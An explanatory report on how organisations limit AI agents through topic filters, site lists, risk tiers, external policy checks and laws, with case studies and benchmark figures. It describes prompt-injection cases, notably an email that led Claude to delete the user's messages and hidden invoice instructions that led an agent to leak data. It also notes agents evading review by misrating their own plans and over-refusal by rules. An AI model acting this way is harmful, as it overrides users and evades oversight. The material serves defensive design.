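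AWS gives its FinOps Agent, a preview product that analyses a company's spending on Amazon's cloud, a fixed topic and very few tools. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, the agent answers only questions about managing cloud costs, and administrators cannot change that. It can query cost data freely, but only three of its actions affect other systems: creating an issue in the task tracker Jira, commenting on one, and posting a message in the chat tool Slack. The agent asks for approval before writing to Jira in a chat or on-demand task, while users authorise those writes in advance for scheduled or event-based automations. Slack messages never need approval, so if the agent posted confidential spending figures to the wrong channel, the topic restriction would not prevent it and no one would have reviewed the message.

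The mechanisms differ in how far they depend on the agent's own model:

| Mechanism | How the restriction takes effect | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The agent's model has to follow it | The agent handles the subject with all its tools |
| Topic classifier | A separate model flags the text and software blocks it | The agent handles that message with all its tools |
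| Routing to sub-agents | A model picks the sub-agent and software supplies only its tools | The agent has the tools of the wrong sub-agent |
| Website list | Software compares the address with a list | The agent can use a sensitive site that the list omits |

Every method except the prompt instruction enforces the restriction outside the agent's model. Classifiers and routers still make their own statistical errors. A website list applies the same way every time, but someone has to keep it complete.

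### Sensitive websites

Browsing agents can do most of what their users can do on a website, including on sites where the user is logged in, so developers restrict them by type of site. This is closer to restricting them by domain, because actions on a bank's website affect the user's finances. It still doesn't prevent some financial harm, since an agent can also spend the user's money at an online shop with a saved card.

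Before Google's agent in Chrome opens a site that deals with, for example, banking or personal medical information, the browser checks the address against a list and asks the user to confirm (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Parker makes a weaker commitment for purchases and messages, saying that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

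In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a web page or an email. The hidden text might cause a model to treat a payment as needing no confirmation, but it cannot change the result of comparing an address with a list. Google (2026) stated in guidance for developers that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, because language models are probabilistic.

Companies started with strict rules for sensitive sites and have since relaxed some of them. Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content in the pilot of its browser extension (*Piloting Claude in Chrome*, 2025). Its help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now lists only adult and pirated sites as blocked, and states that Claude asks permission before opening financial sites. However, Anthropic's troubleshooting page still lists banks and investment platforms among the sites blocked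 by default.

OpenAI first relied on users to supervise its agents on sensitive sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" that paused the agent in sensitive contexts, such as a logged-in email or bank account, when the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI's browser Atlas, which it scheduled to shut down in August 2026, also paused on sites such as financial institutions to make sure the user was watching. At first, the cloud browser in ChatGPT could not sign in to websites or complete payments. Under newer rules in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users can sign in through a secure form, and the agent can keep working after they close their computer.

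The table gives the rules in late 2026. The Google row draws on Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and Claude's payment rule comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

| Agent | Sensitive sites | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Asks the user to confirm before it accesses highly sensitive financial or health data | May ask the user to take over and finalise the transaction |
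| Claude in Chrome | Blocks adult and pirated content; asks permission for financial sites | Prohibited, whatever permissions the user has given |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Asks before any new site by default; users can allow or block individual sites | Asks the user to confirm, even on an allowed site |

All three companies now have rules about what an agent may do, as well as which sites it may visit. In the 2025 pilot, Claude could make a purchase if the user confirmed it but could not open a bank's website. Now it can open the bank's website with permission but cannot buy anything. Google asks users to confirm before Gemini sends an email, and Anthropic bars Claude from permanently deleting one. Such rules let an agent fetch a receipt from a sensitive site without letting it move money there.

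OpenAI has published tests of how reliably its agents ask for confirmation before acting. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent did so in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 100% of financial transactions. It was less reliable at refusing tasks that OpenAI had prohibited. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for an earlier agent, an o3-based version of Operator. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports confirmation scores of 94% in general, 98% for high-stakes communications and 100% for financial transactions. The confirmation tests only measure whether the agent asks, and a user can still approve a bad payment.

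There is less evidence on whether blocking sites works. Anthropic ran 123 test cases of prompt injection during its pilot. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The safeguards included blocked site categories, better instructions and other measures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of blocking. In one successful attack from before the safeguards, an email contained instructions to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and Claude followed them. Blocking sites for banking and pirated films would not have stopped this attack, because it happened in the user's inbox.

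Attacks have since become much less successful. Anthropic reports a success rate below 0.08% in internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8, and in OpenAI's tests Astra withstood 99.79% of injection attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Stricter site blocking can't explain Anthropic's improvement, since the company relaxed its rule on financial sites in the meantime. Site lists are still useful because an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at a 0.08% success rate would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once, and blocking a bank's website prevents the agent from moving money there even if an attack succeeds.

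### Is subject a good guide to harm?

The main objection to topic restrictions is that a request's topic is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that off-topic prompts may be benign. An on-topic action can also be harmful, such as issuing a wrong refund. Sensitive topics also lead to unnecessary refusals. OpenAI tests its models for refusing legitimate requests, "especially when a topic is sensitive or easy to misinterpret", and found that Astra did this less than its predecessors.

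The objection is strongest for agents that take actions. When an answer itself can cause harm, as with medical or investment advice, its topic is a fairly good guide to the risk, and filtering out the answer also prevents the harm. But the risk of a refund depends on the amount, the order and the customer, which a topic classifier doesn't evaluate.

Defenders of narrow scope can reply that it reduces the tools and data an agent needs. In Parker's account of Chrome, a separate check decides which websites are relevant to each task. Under the full design, the agent may only read some relevant sites but may also click and type on others, and Chrome can withhold the content of irrelevant sites from it. An attacker who took control of the agent during a search for T-shirts could not then use it to read the user's email. Google's first version used a single set of sites on which the agent could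 both read and act. The check uses a model, so it can be wrong about which sites are relevant, but it never receives the web pages in which an attacker might hide instructions.

This reply holds only if the team removes the access that a narrow scope makes unnecessary, since a topic filter alone leaves every tool in place. A narrow scope also does not reduce the risk from tools the job requires. The retailer's agent still needs the refund tool even if it handles only orders and returns, so the retailer has to decide separately which refunds an employee should check.

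## How are domains and actions sorted into risk tiers?

A risk tier is a group of domains or actions that share one review rule because their possible harm is similar. The retailer might let its agent pay small refunds alone, have an employee check larger ones and bar the agent from paying the largest. To set those limits, it needs a measure of risk, and most schemes combine the likelihood of an error with the harm it would do.

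### Likelihood times impact

The simplest measure multiplies the two. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a $50 refund carries an expected loss of $1 and a $500 refund an expected loss of $10. A check costs money too. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *p* the share of refunds that are wrong and *q* the share of wrong refunds that the reviewer catches. A check then saves more than it costs, on average, if

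refund amount > *c* / (*pq*).

If a check costs $2, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and the error rate is 2%, the line falls at $125. If the error rate were 0.5%, it would fall at $500.

Multiplying the chance of an error by the size of the loss treats some very different risks as equal. A 10% chance of losing $100 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $100,000 both give an expected loss of $10, but a small shop might not survive losing $100,000. Rare errors are also hard to measure, and there is no agreed price for a deleted account or a leaked address. Tier schemes therefore tend to use rough grades, and they often require review of severe or irreversible actions even when errors seem unlikely.

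Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026 and updated in June, lists factors that affect the impact and the likelihood of an agent's errors. The main ones are:

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain's tolerance of error | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Personal data of customers |
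| Read or write access | Impact | Can only read a database | Can change it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| External access | Both | Internal tools and trusted documents | Outside services and the open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |

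External access affects both because an agent can leak data to outsiders and outsiders can plant instructions in what the agent reads. IMDA also expects more errors when several agents interact, and advises caution about agents from outside providers, which an organisation may not be able to fully inspect or control.

IMDA doesn't weight the factors on its list, so the list can't be used to tell whether an agent that reads medical records is riskier than one that edits a public website. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* is more specific and rates similar factors at three levels each. For example, it rates reversibility as "fully reversible", "partially reversible" or "irreversible or cascading".

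These factors describe a whole use of an agent. For individual actions, IMDA suggests requiring human approval at checkpoints such as these:

- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
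- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that a user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

Taken literally, this list would require an employee to check every message and refund from the retailer's agent. IMDA offers the checkpoints as examples, and the companies in its case studies apply them more loosely.

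### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its own ServiceNow system for internal IT requests with an agent built on its platform, Hero. Before the launch, it scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. The scores determined each ticket type's tier, which set how much the agent could do alone.

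| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses, then waits for an engineer's approval |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

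In tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who filed the ticket confirms it or objects, until the ticket is closed. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a designated reviewer audits a sample of these records biweekly. In tier 2, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, reports the probable cause and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve. Dayos may open parts of tier 3 later, if safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection work in practice.

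Whether an action can be overseen depends as much on the reviewer as on the action. If nobody has the time or knowledge to review a severe action properly, it is better not to let the agent take it.

The switch took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. Dayos reports no error rates for the agent's work or its sorting of tickets into tiers, so the case shows that a company can run such a scheme but not how safe it is. The degree of automation is also unclear. A company announcement on CIO Dive (2026) puts 60% of tickets in tier 1, as the framework does, while Vietnam Investment Review's *Dayos launches Athena as Oracle, Workday AMS replacement* reports that the agent resolves 60% of *tier 1* tickets autonomously. If both figures are right, the tier 1 tickets that the agent resolves autonomously make up 36% of all tickets.

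The boundary between the tiers is also debatable. Access requests are in tier 1 and permission modifications in tier 3, although giving someone access usually means changing their permissions. Password resets are only partly reversible. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset an employee's password, an engineer can reset it again, but the impostor may already have read the employee's email. Asking the user to confirm the reset would not help, because the impostor would be the one confirming it.

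### Why a domain is too broad for one tier

Reading a medical record and changing a dose both belong to medicine, but a wrong dose can kill a patient. Suppose a hospital puts all of medicine in its strictest tier, where a doctor must approve every action, and its agent reads 50 records for every dose it changes. The doctor gets 51 requests per dose change, only one of which could directly alter a patient's treatment. If the hospital relaxes the tier to reduce the doctor's workload, the dose change also goes through unreviewed.

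Some researchers therefore sort actions without regard to domain. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how language models choose tools, used keywords to sort 968 tools by the risk of the next action. It put 920 in the low tier, 27 in the medium tier and 21 in the high tier, which included sending email, deleting accounts and running commands. Organisations with a similar mix of tools could restrict the few most dangerous ones and leave most alone. However, the low tier covers read-only access, even to financial data, so a keyword scheme like this would miss a leak of salary data.

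*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes of action, ranked mainly by reversibility, with creating further agents at the top. Based on actions alone, it rates a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A separate adjustment for data can raise the read-only agent's rating considerably.

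Domain still matters, because the same action can do more harm in one domain than in another. A wrong message about a cancer test could delay treatment, which is worse than the nuisance of a wrong message about a parcel. A workable scheme therefore sorts actions by risk within each domain. For example, X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, lets its agents score and rank candidates but leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. The ranking can still affect who is shortlisted, because it can determine which candidates a busy recruiter looks at.

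### Sorting by action type, environment and value

Sorting by type of action is the easiest method to set up. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a manual page for the company's software development platform, divides tools into those that read, write or delete. By default, reads run without a prompt, while writes and deletions need the user's approval. Administrators can also deny a tool, which hides it from the agent.

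If the retailer copied these defaults, employees would have to approve every message and refund, and a $5 refund would be treated the same as an account deletion. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* reduces the number of approvals with a middle tier. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. Notification only helps if the operator can still do something about an error.

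Assigning a tier requires looking at a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on agents that run on small language models, assigns tiers to calls together with their arguments, so a deletion with a filter can rank lower than the same deletion without one. The cleanup in Malhotra's example would have moved to a higher tier once its filter came out empty. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a proposal for developers' own settings, applies the same idea to a tool that runs commands. A developer could allow all commands for the package manager npm, require a prompt before any that publish a package, and deny commands that erase whole folders. If several rules matched, the strictest would apply.

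Actions can be sorted by environment, meaning where the change takes effect. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* recommends full automation for documentation, automatic checks for routine updates to software components, and explicit approval for changes to infrastructure. Deploying to production, the live system that customers use, requires named reviewers and evidence for an audit. A small edit to a workflow file is riskier than a small edit to a README file because the workflow file controls how the whole project is built and released.

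Sorting by value suits refunds especially well. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives an example rule that permits refunds under $1,000, so the system allows a test refund of $500 and denies one of $2,000. Such rules need testing at the exact limit. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its sample rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500.

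The retailer could combine all three methods, using AWS's tiers and adding a closed tier like the one at Dayos:

| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order for the customer it belongs to | Autonomous | The customer may see this information anyway |
| Reply to that customer | Notify | Nobody can unsend it, but most errors do little harm |
| Refund up to $125 | Autonomous | On average, a check costs more than it saves |
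| Refund more than $125, up to $1,000 | Approve | A check saves more than it costs |
| Refund more than $1,000 | Closed | An employee takes over the case |
| Export many customers' orders | Closed | It only reads data, but a leak would affect many people |
| Delete an account in a test system | Autonomous | No customer is affected |
| Delete a live account | Approve | An error is hard to repair |

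The $125 line is valid only if customers don't react to it. If dishonest customers learn that nobody checks refunds below that amount, they will ask for $120, and the error rate used to calculate the line will be out of date. They can also ask repeatedly, which the retailer can limit only with a cumulative ceiling, such as the daily cap on total refunds.

### Why enforcement belongs outside the model

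If the retailer put these tiers only in the system prompt, a customer could try to persuade the model to ignore them, for example by falsely claiming that a manager had approved the refund. A permission check outside the model, like Chrome's list of sensitive websites, can't be bypassed this way. Ordinary software compares the refund amount with $125 and checks the retailer's records for an employee's approval.

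*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" policies and advises against them wherever software can enforce a concrete rule. IMDA gives similar advice, especially for higher-risk actions, but notes that a model can be the better safeguard where fixed rules can't capture the risk, as with harmful content. A fixed rule can check whether an amount is within a limit but not whether a kettle was really faulty.

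*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how much difference such a check makes, testing an agent built on an open 26-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. With the retail policy only in the agent's prompt, 188 of its 611 calls that changed something (30.8%) broke a rule. A check outside the model reduced this to 40 of 582 (6.9%). In the airline tests, the rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Under a more lenient reading of the rule about asking customers for confirmation, the retail violation rate fell by a factor of 2.6 instead of 4.5.

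*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every agent had the policy in its prompt, and some also had an external check. The check blocked at least one action in 72 of the 342 combinations of retail task and model, so even these much stronger models proposed actions that broke the enforced rules. With the check, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, which could be chance. Newer models may gain even less. A better reason for the retailer to use a check is that it can stop a bad deletion, even if the model rarely proposes one.

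A badly written rule is enforced as reliably as a good one. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, and the resulting rule blocked every tool until then, including the two look-ups needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 13% of the proposed retail rules and 37% of the airline rules for structural faults of this kind. Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules over records of past runs. They found that another rule, from an earlier test domain, was formally sound but refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had completed their task. The retailer could run the same test before switching on its own rules.

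The check also needs trustworthy information about risk. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool's supplier can label it as read-only or destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a dishonest supplier could give the read-only label to a tool that deletes files. Microsoft's sample workflow has a related weakness, because it takes the risk rating from the agent's own plan. A plan waits for approval if its rating is missing or is anything other than "low", but an agent that wrongly rates its plan as low avoids review. It would be safer to calculate the rating from the files that the plan changes.

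The rules may also not apply everywhere an agent runs. GitLab lists as a known issue that its rules have no effect on agents in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code automatically. GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied* reports the same problem for some sessions on developers' own computers. In its example, a developer still got a prompt for a command that an administrator had allowed. This error was cautious, but the administrator's rules for denying tools had no effect there either.

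### When software can undo the record but not the effect

Reversing a change in a system doesn't always reverse its effects. A hospital can quickly restore the old dose in a patient's record, but that won't undo the harm if a nurse has already given the wrong one. IMDA makes a similar point about changes that trigger obligations, such as entering into a contract. Sources can disagree about even ordinary actions for this reason. IMDA gives scheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversed action, while *Do I Need the Cloud?* puts rescheduling a meeting and notifying the attendees in the same tier as sending an external email. The calendar is easy to correct in both cases, but an attendee may already have booked a train to get to the meeting.

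A useful test is whether someone would notice the error before anyone acts on it. The retailer can make this more likely by adding a delay. If it locks an account first and deletes the data 30 days later, a customer who can't log in has time to complain, and an employee can restore the account. Deletion could then reasonably move to a lower tier. Refunds are harder to reverse than they look, because the retailer may have to ask for the money back once it reaches the customer's bank account.

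### Actions that nobody has sorted

Suppose the retailer adds a tool that issues store credit but forgets to give it a tier. Under AWS's rules the tool stays blocked, because the system denies every action that no rule permits. IMDA also recommends denying new actions that have no approval policy, and the Model Context Protocol treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. GitLab's manual is ambiguous, because it gives "Always Ask" as the default for writes and deletions but also states that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". An administrator would do well to set a rule for every tool.

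Denying tools by default interrupts legitimate work, but somebody will probably notice on the first day that the agent can't issue credit. If the tool were allowed by default, the retailer might not notice until it had given away a lot of money. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a compromise in which software blocks known dangerous actions, allows known safe ones and sends everything else to a person. It also warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

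New actions can also appear inside a tool that already has a tier, such as a command line or a browser. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, lets developers permanently approve a pattern of commands, such as commands that fetch documentation. If a later command fits the pattern but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require approval again.

### When permitted actions add up to harm

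The retailer's agent could look up one customer's order and then include the address in a message to a different customer. Both actions are in low tiers, but together they leak personal data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the tool is permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

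People may also miss unsafe requests. In a study with 80 volunteers, those who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests, some of which were unsafe only because of earlier steps. Others saw a screen that showed the user's original restriction and linked the request to the relevant earlier steps, and they approved 24%.

Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records which data each file came from. It has to record how the agent made each file too, because permitted totals and forbidden copies come from the same rows. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that occurred fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

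A simpler approach raises an action's tier according to what the agent has already read. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested a rule that blocks external email once an agent has read both sensitive data and untrusted content. A planted instruction succeeded in all five trials when the agent had only a warning in its prompt, and in none of the five with the rule. Such rules can also block a lot of ordinary work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, an agent with GPT-4o completed 83.7% of normal tasks without an external check, but 33.2% under a rule that blocked consequential actions after it had read untrusted content. It completed 62.5% under a narrower rule that checked whether the user had requested each action and where the action's target came from.

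The broad rule would suit the retailer badly. Every customer message is untrusted content and nearly every order contains personal data, so almost every reply would need review. Restricting the look-up tool to the verified customer's own orders would prevent the leak without tracking anything, because the agent would have no other customer's address to send.

Some harm is not visible in any single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that, for certain policies, a monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant run cannot detect any violations. A policy of this general type might require a retailer's agent to give similar refunds for similar complaints, wherever the customers live. Each refund may be within its limit and reasonable by itself, so the retailer would have to compare refunds across neighbourhoods to check whether the agent treats them equally.

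## Which limits do laws and AI companies' terms already impose?

A retailer can mostly choose its own tiers for refunds and account deletions. A bank whose agent judges loan applications has less freedom, because European law and AI companies' terms call for human involvement in those decisions. These rules depend on the domain or on how a decision affects someone, and they don't cap how many actions an agent may take. A Utah pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions combines a list of permitted medicines with a set number of early cases that physicians must check.

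### The EU AI Act's list of uses

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can qualify. One covers regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside assessment before sale. The other covers systems intended for the sensitive uses that Annex III of the Act lists under eight areas.

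| Area | A use on the list | A nearby use that is not |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance | Confirming that someone is who they claim to be |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water or electricity | Tools used only for cybersecurity |
| Education | Deciding admissions, grading, detecting cheating | Timetabling classes |
| Employment | Filtering applications, deciding promotions or dismissals | Drafting a job advertisement |
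| Essential services | Assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance | Detecting financial fraud, pricing car insurance |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Scheduling patrol cars for maintenance |
| Migration | Examining asylum and visa applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and elections | Helping a judge interpret the law | Organising the logistics of a campaign |

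The Act therefore classifies specific uses within a domain rather than the whole domain. Annex III doesn't cover the retailer's agent, whether it answers questions or deletes accounts. It would cover the agent if the retailer offered payment by instalments and had the agent assess each customer's creditworthiness. Annex III also omits most of medicine, and an agent that renewed prescriptions in the EU would more likely be high-risk as a medical device.

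Article 6(3) exempts a listed use that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format
- improve work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment
- do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents

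A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*.

The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or reliability. X0PA's agents, which rank job candidates but leave the selection to people, would almost certainly count as high-risk in the EU. The exceptions will also be hard to apply to agents with many tools. A recruitment agent that only formats CVs might qualify, but probably not if it also has a tool for rejecting applicants. A company that uses a general-purpose assistant to screen applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

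These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Guidance is also late. The original Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation only in May.

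### What human oversight the Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

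Suppose a bank's agent takes 30 actions to process a loan application, from reading payslips to sending a rejection letter. Under these articles, the bank needs a competent employee who can intervene and overrule the agent. The articles don't specify which of the 30 actions the employee must check, whether the check must come before the letter goes out, or how many applications one employee may oversee. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context, so a bank that let the agent reject applicants without human review would have to justify that choice. But it could propose an approval gate, live monitoring or both.

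Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No article sets a maximum number of actions. This is understandable, since the Act covers both exam grading and power grids, and one cap could hardly suit both. The Act leaves the choice to providers and deployers, as Singapore's voluntary framework does.

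### When a decision needs a person under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For decisions based on contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

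The test in Article 22 concerns a decision's effect on the person rather than its domain. Refusing a $20 refund probably has too small an effect to qualify, but the retailer's agent would probably meet the test if it closed the account of a trader who earns a living on the retailer's marketplace. The number of actions is irrelevant, because a single decision is enough to trigger the right, and look-ups that lead to no decision don't trigger it however many there are.

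An organisation can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines adopted by Europe's data protection authorities in 2018 require the employee's involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

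Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid legal limits on automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose agent recommends rejections if its employees nearly always follow the recommendations. An employee who handles 100 rejections an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to consider all the relevant data.

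### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of customers

Businesses that build agents on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models must also follow that company's usage policies, even in countries with no comparable law. The table compares the policy Anthropic put into effect in September 2025 with OpenAI's policy from October 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, journalism | Critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, product safety components, national security, migration, law enforcement |
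| What needs a person | Advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affect individuals or consumers | High-stakes decisions in these areas; separately, tailored advice that requires a licence |
| Who | A qualified professional in the field | For decisions, a human reviewer with no stated qualification; for advice, a licensed professional |
| When | Before the content goes out or the decision is final | Not specified |

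Anthropic's rule is stricter about who reviews and when, but it applies only to consumer-facing uses. If a law firm uses Claude to draft a memo for its own lawyers, the special requirements do not apply, although the firm's professional duties still do. Anthropic also excludes general wellness advice, such as on nutrition or sleep, from its healthcare category. The retailer's agent might therefore be able to tell a customer how much vitamin D people need without a reviewer, but its advice on taking a supplement with a prescription drug would probably need one.

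Both policies cover advice and decisions, but neither has a general rule for actions. A person has to be involved if an agent decides that someone should get a loan. But an agent that pays an invoice as instructed arguably makes no high-stakes decision, even if it sends the money to the wrong account. Deleting a customer's records could also fall outside both lists. The policies depend largely on customers' cooperation, since a model provider can't easily tell whether a doctor read an answer before a patient did. Anthropic's ban on payments by Claude in Chrome, by contrast, limits the product itself.

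### Utah's list of medicines and its first 250 patients

Utah can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its first such agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, limits the system to renewing 192 listed medicines. The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days.

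A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with prescription records in the Surescripts network, and the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

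The original agreement loosened the physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Reaching 250 allows the state to remove the approval gate, unlike reaching a cap on an agent's run, which returns control to a person. The agreement also limits how many times each patient may renew a medicine before seeing a clinician, which is closer to an ordinary cap.

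A sample of 250 cases is weak evidence of safety. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, they could be about 95% confident only that the true rate was below 1.2%. At a rate just under that, about 12 of the next 1,000 patients could receive a dangerous renewal before a physician looked at it. The sample would also average only 1.3 cases for each of the 192 medicines. Five of those medicines affect blood clotting, and the system could have passed the first phase after very few renewals of them.

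Utah has since fixed part of this problem. Under the new rule in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to phase 2, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the signed list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine have moved. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the signed agreement counts patients, who may each have several prescriptions.

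Requiring 250 reviews does little unless the results must also meet a minimum standard. The office says an AI tool must ordinarily reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians before it moves to lighter monitoring. The October 2025 agreement lists how often the AI agrees with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

### Results and objections

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when the pilot was still in phase 1. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The system referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals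 overly cautious.

For every 100 requests, the system made 72 recommendations. Physicians initially questioned six or seven of them, and about two had neither physician's support. The 97% figure favors the system because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one physician would have needed more information to approve it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months of operation. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, and the office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

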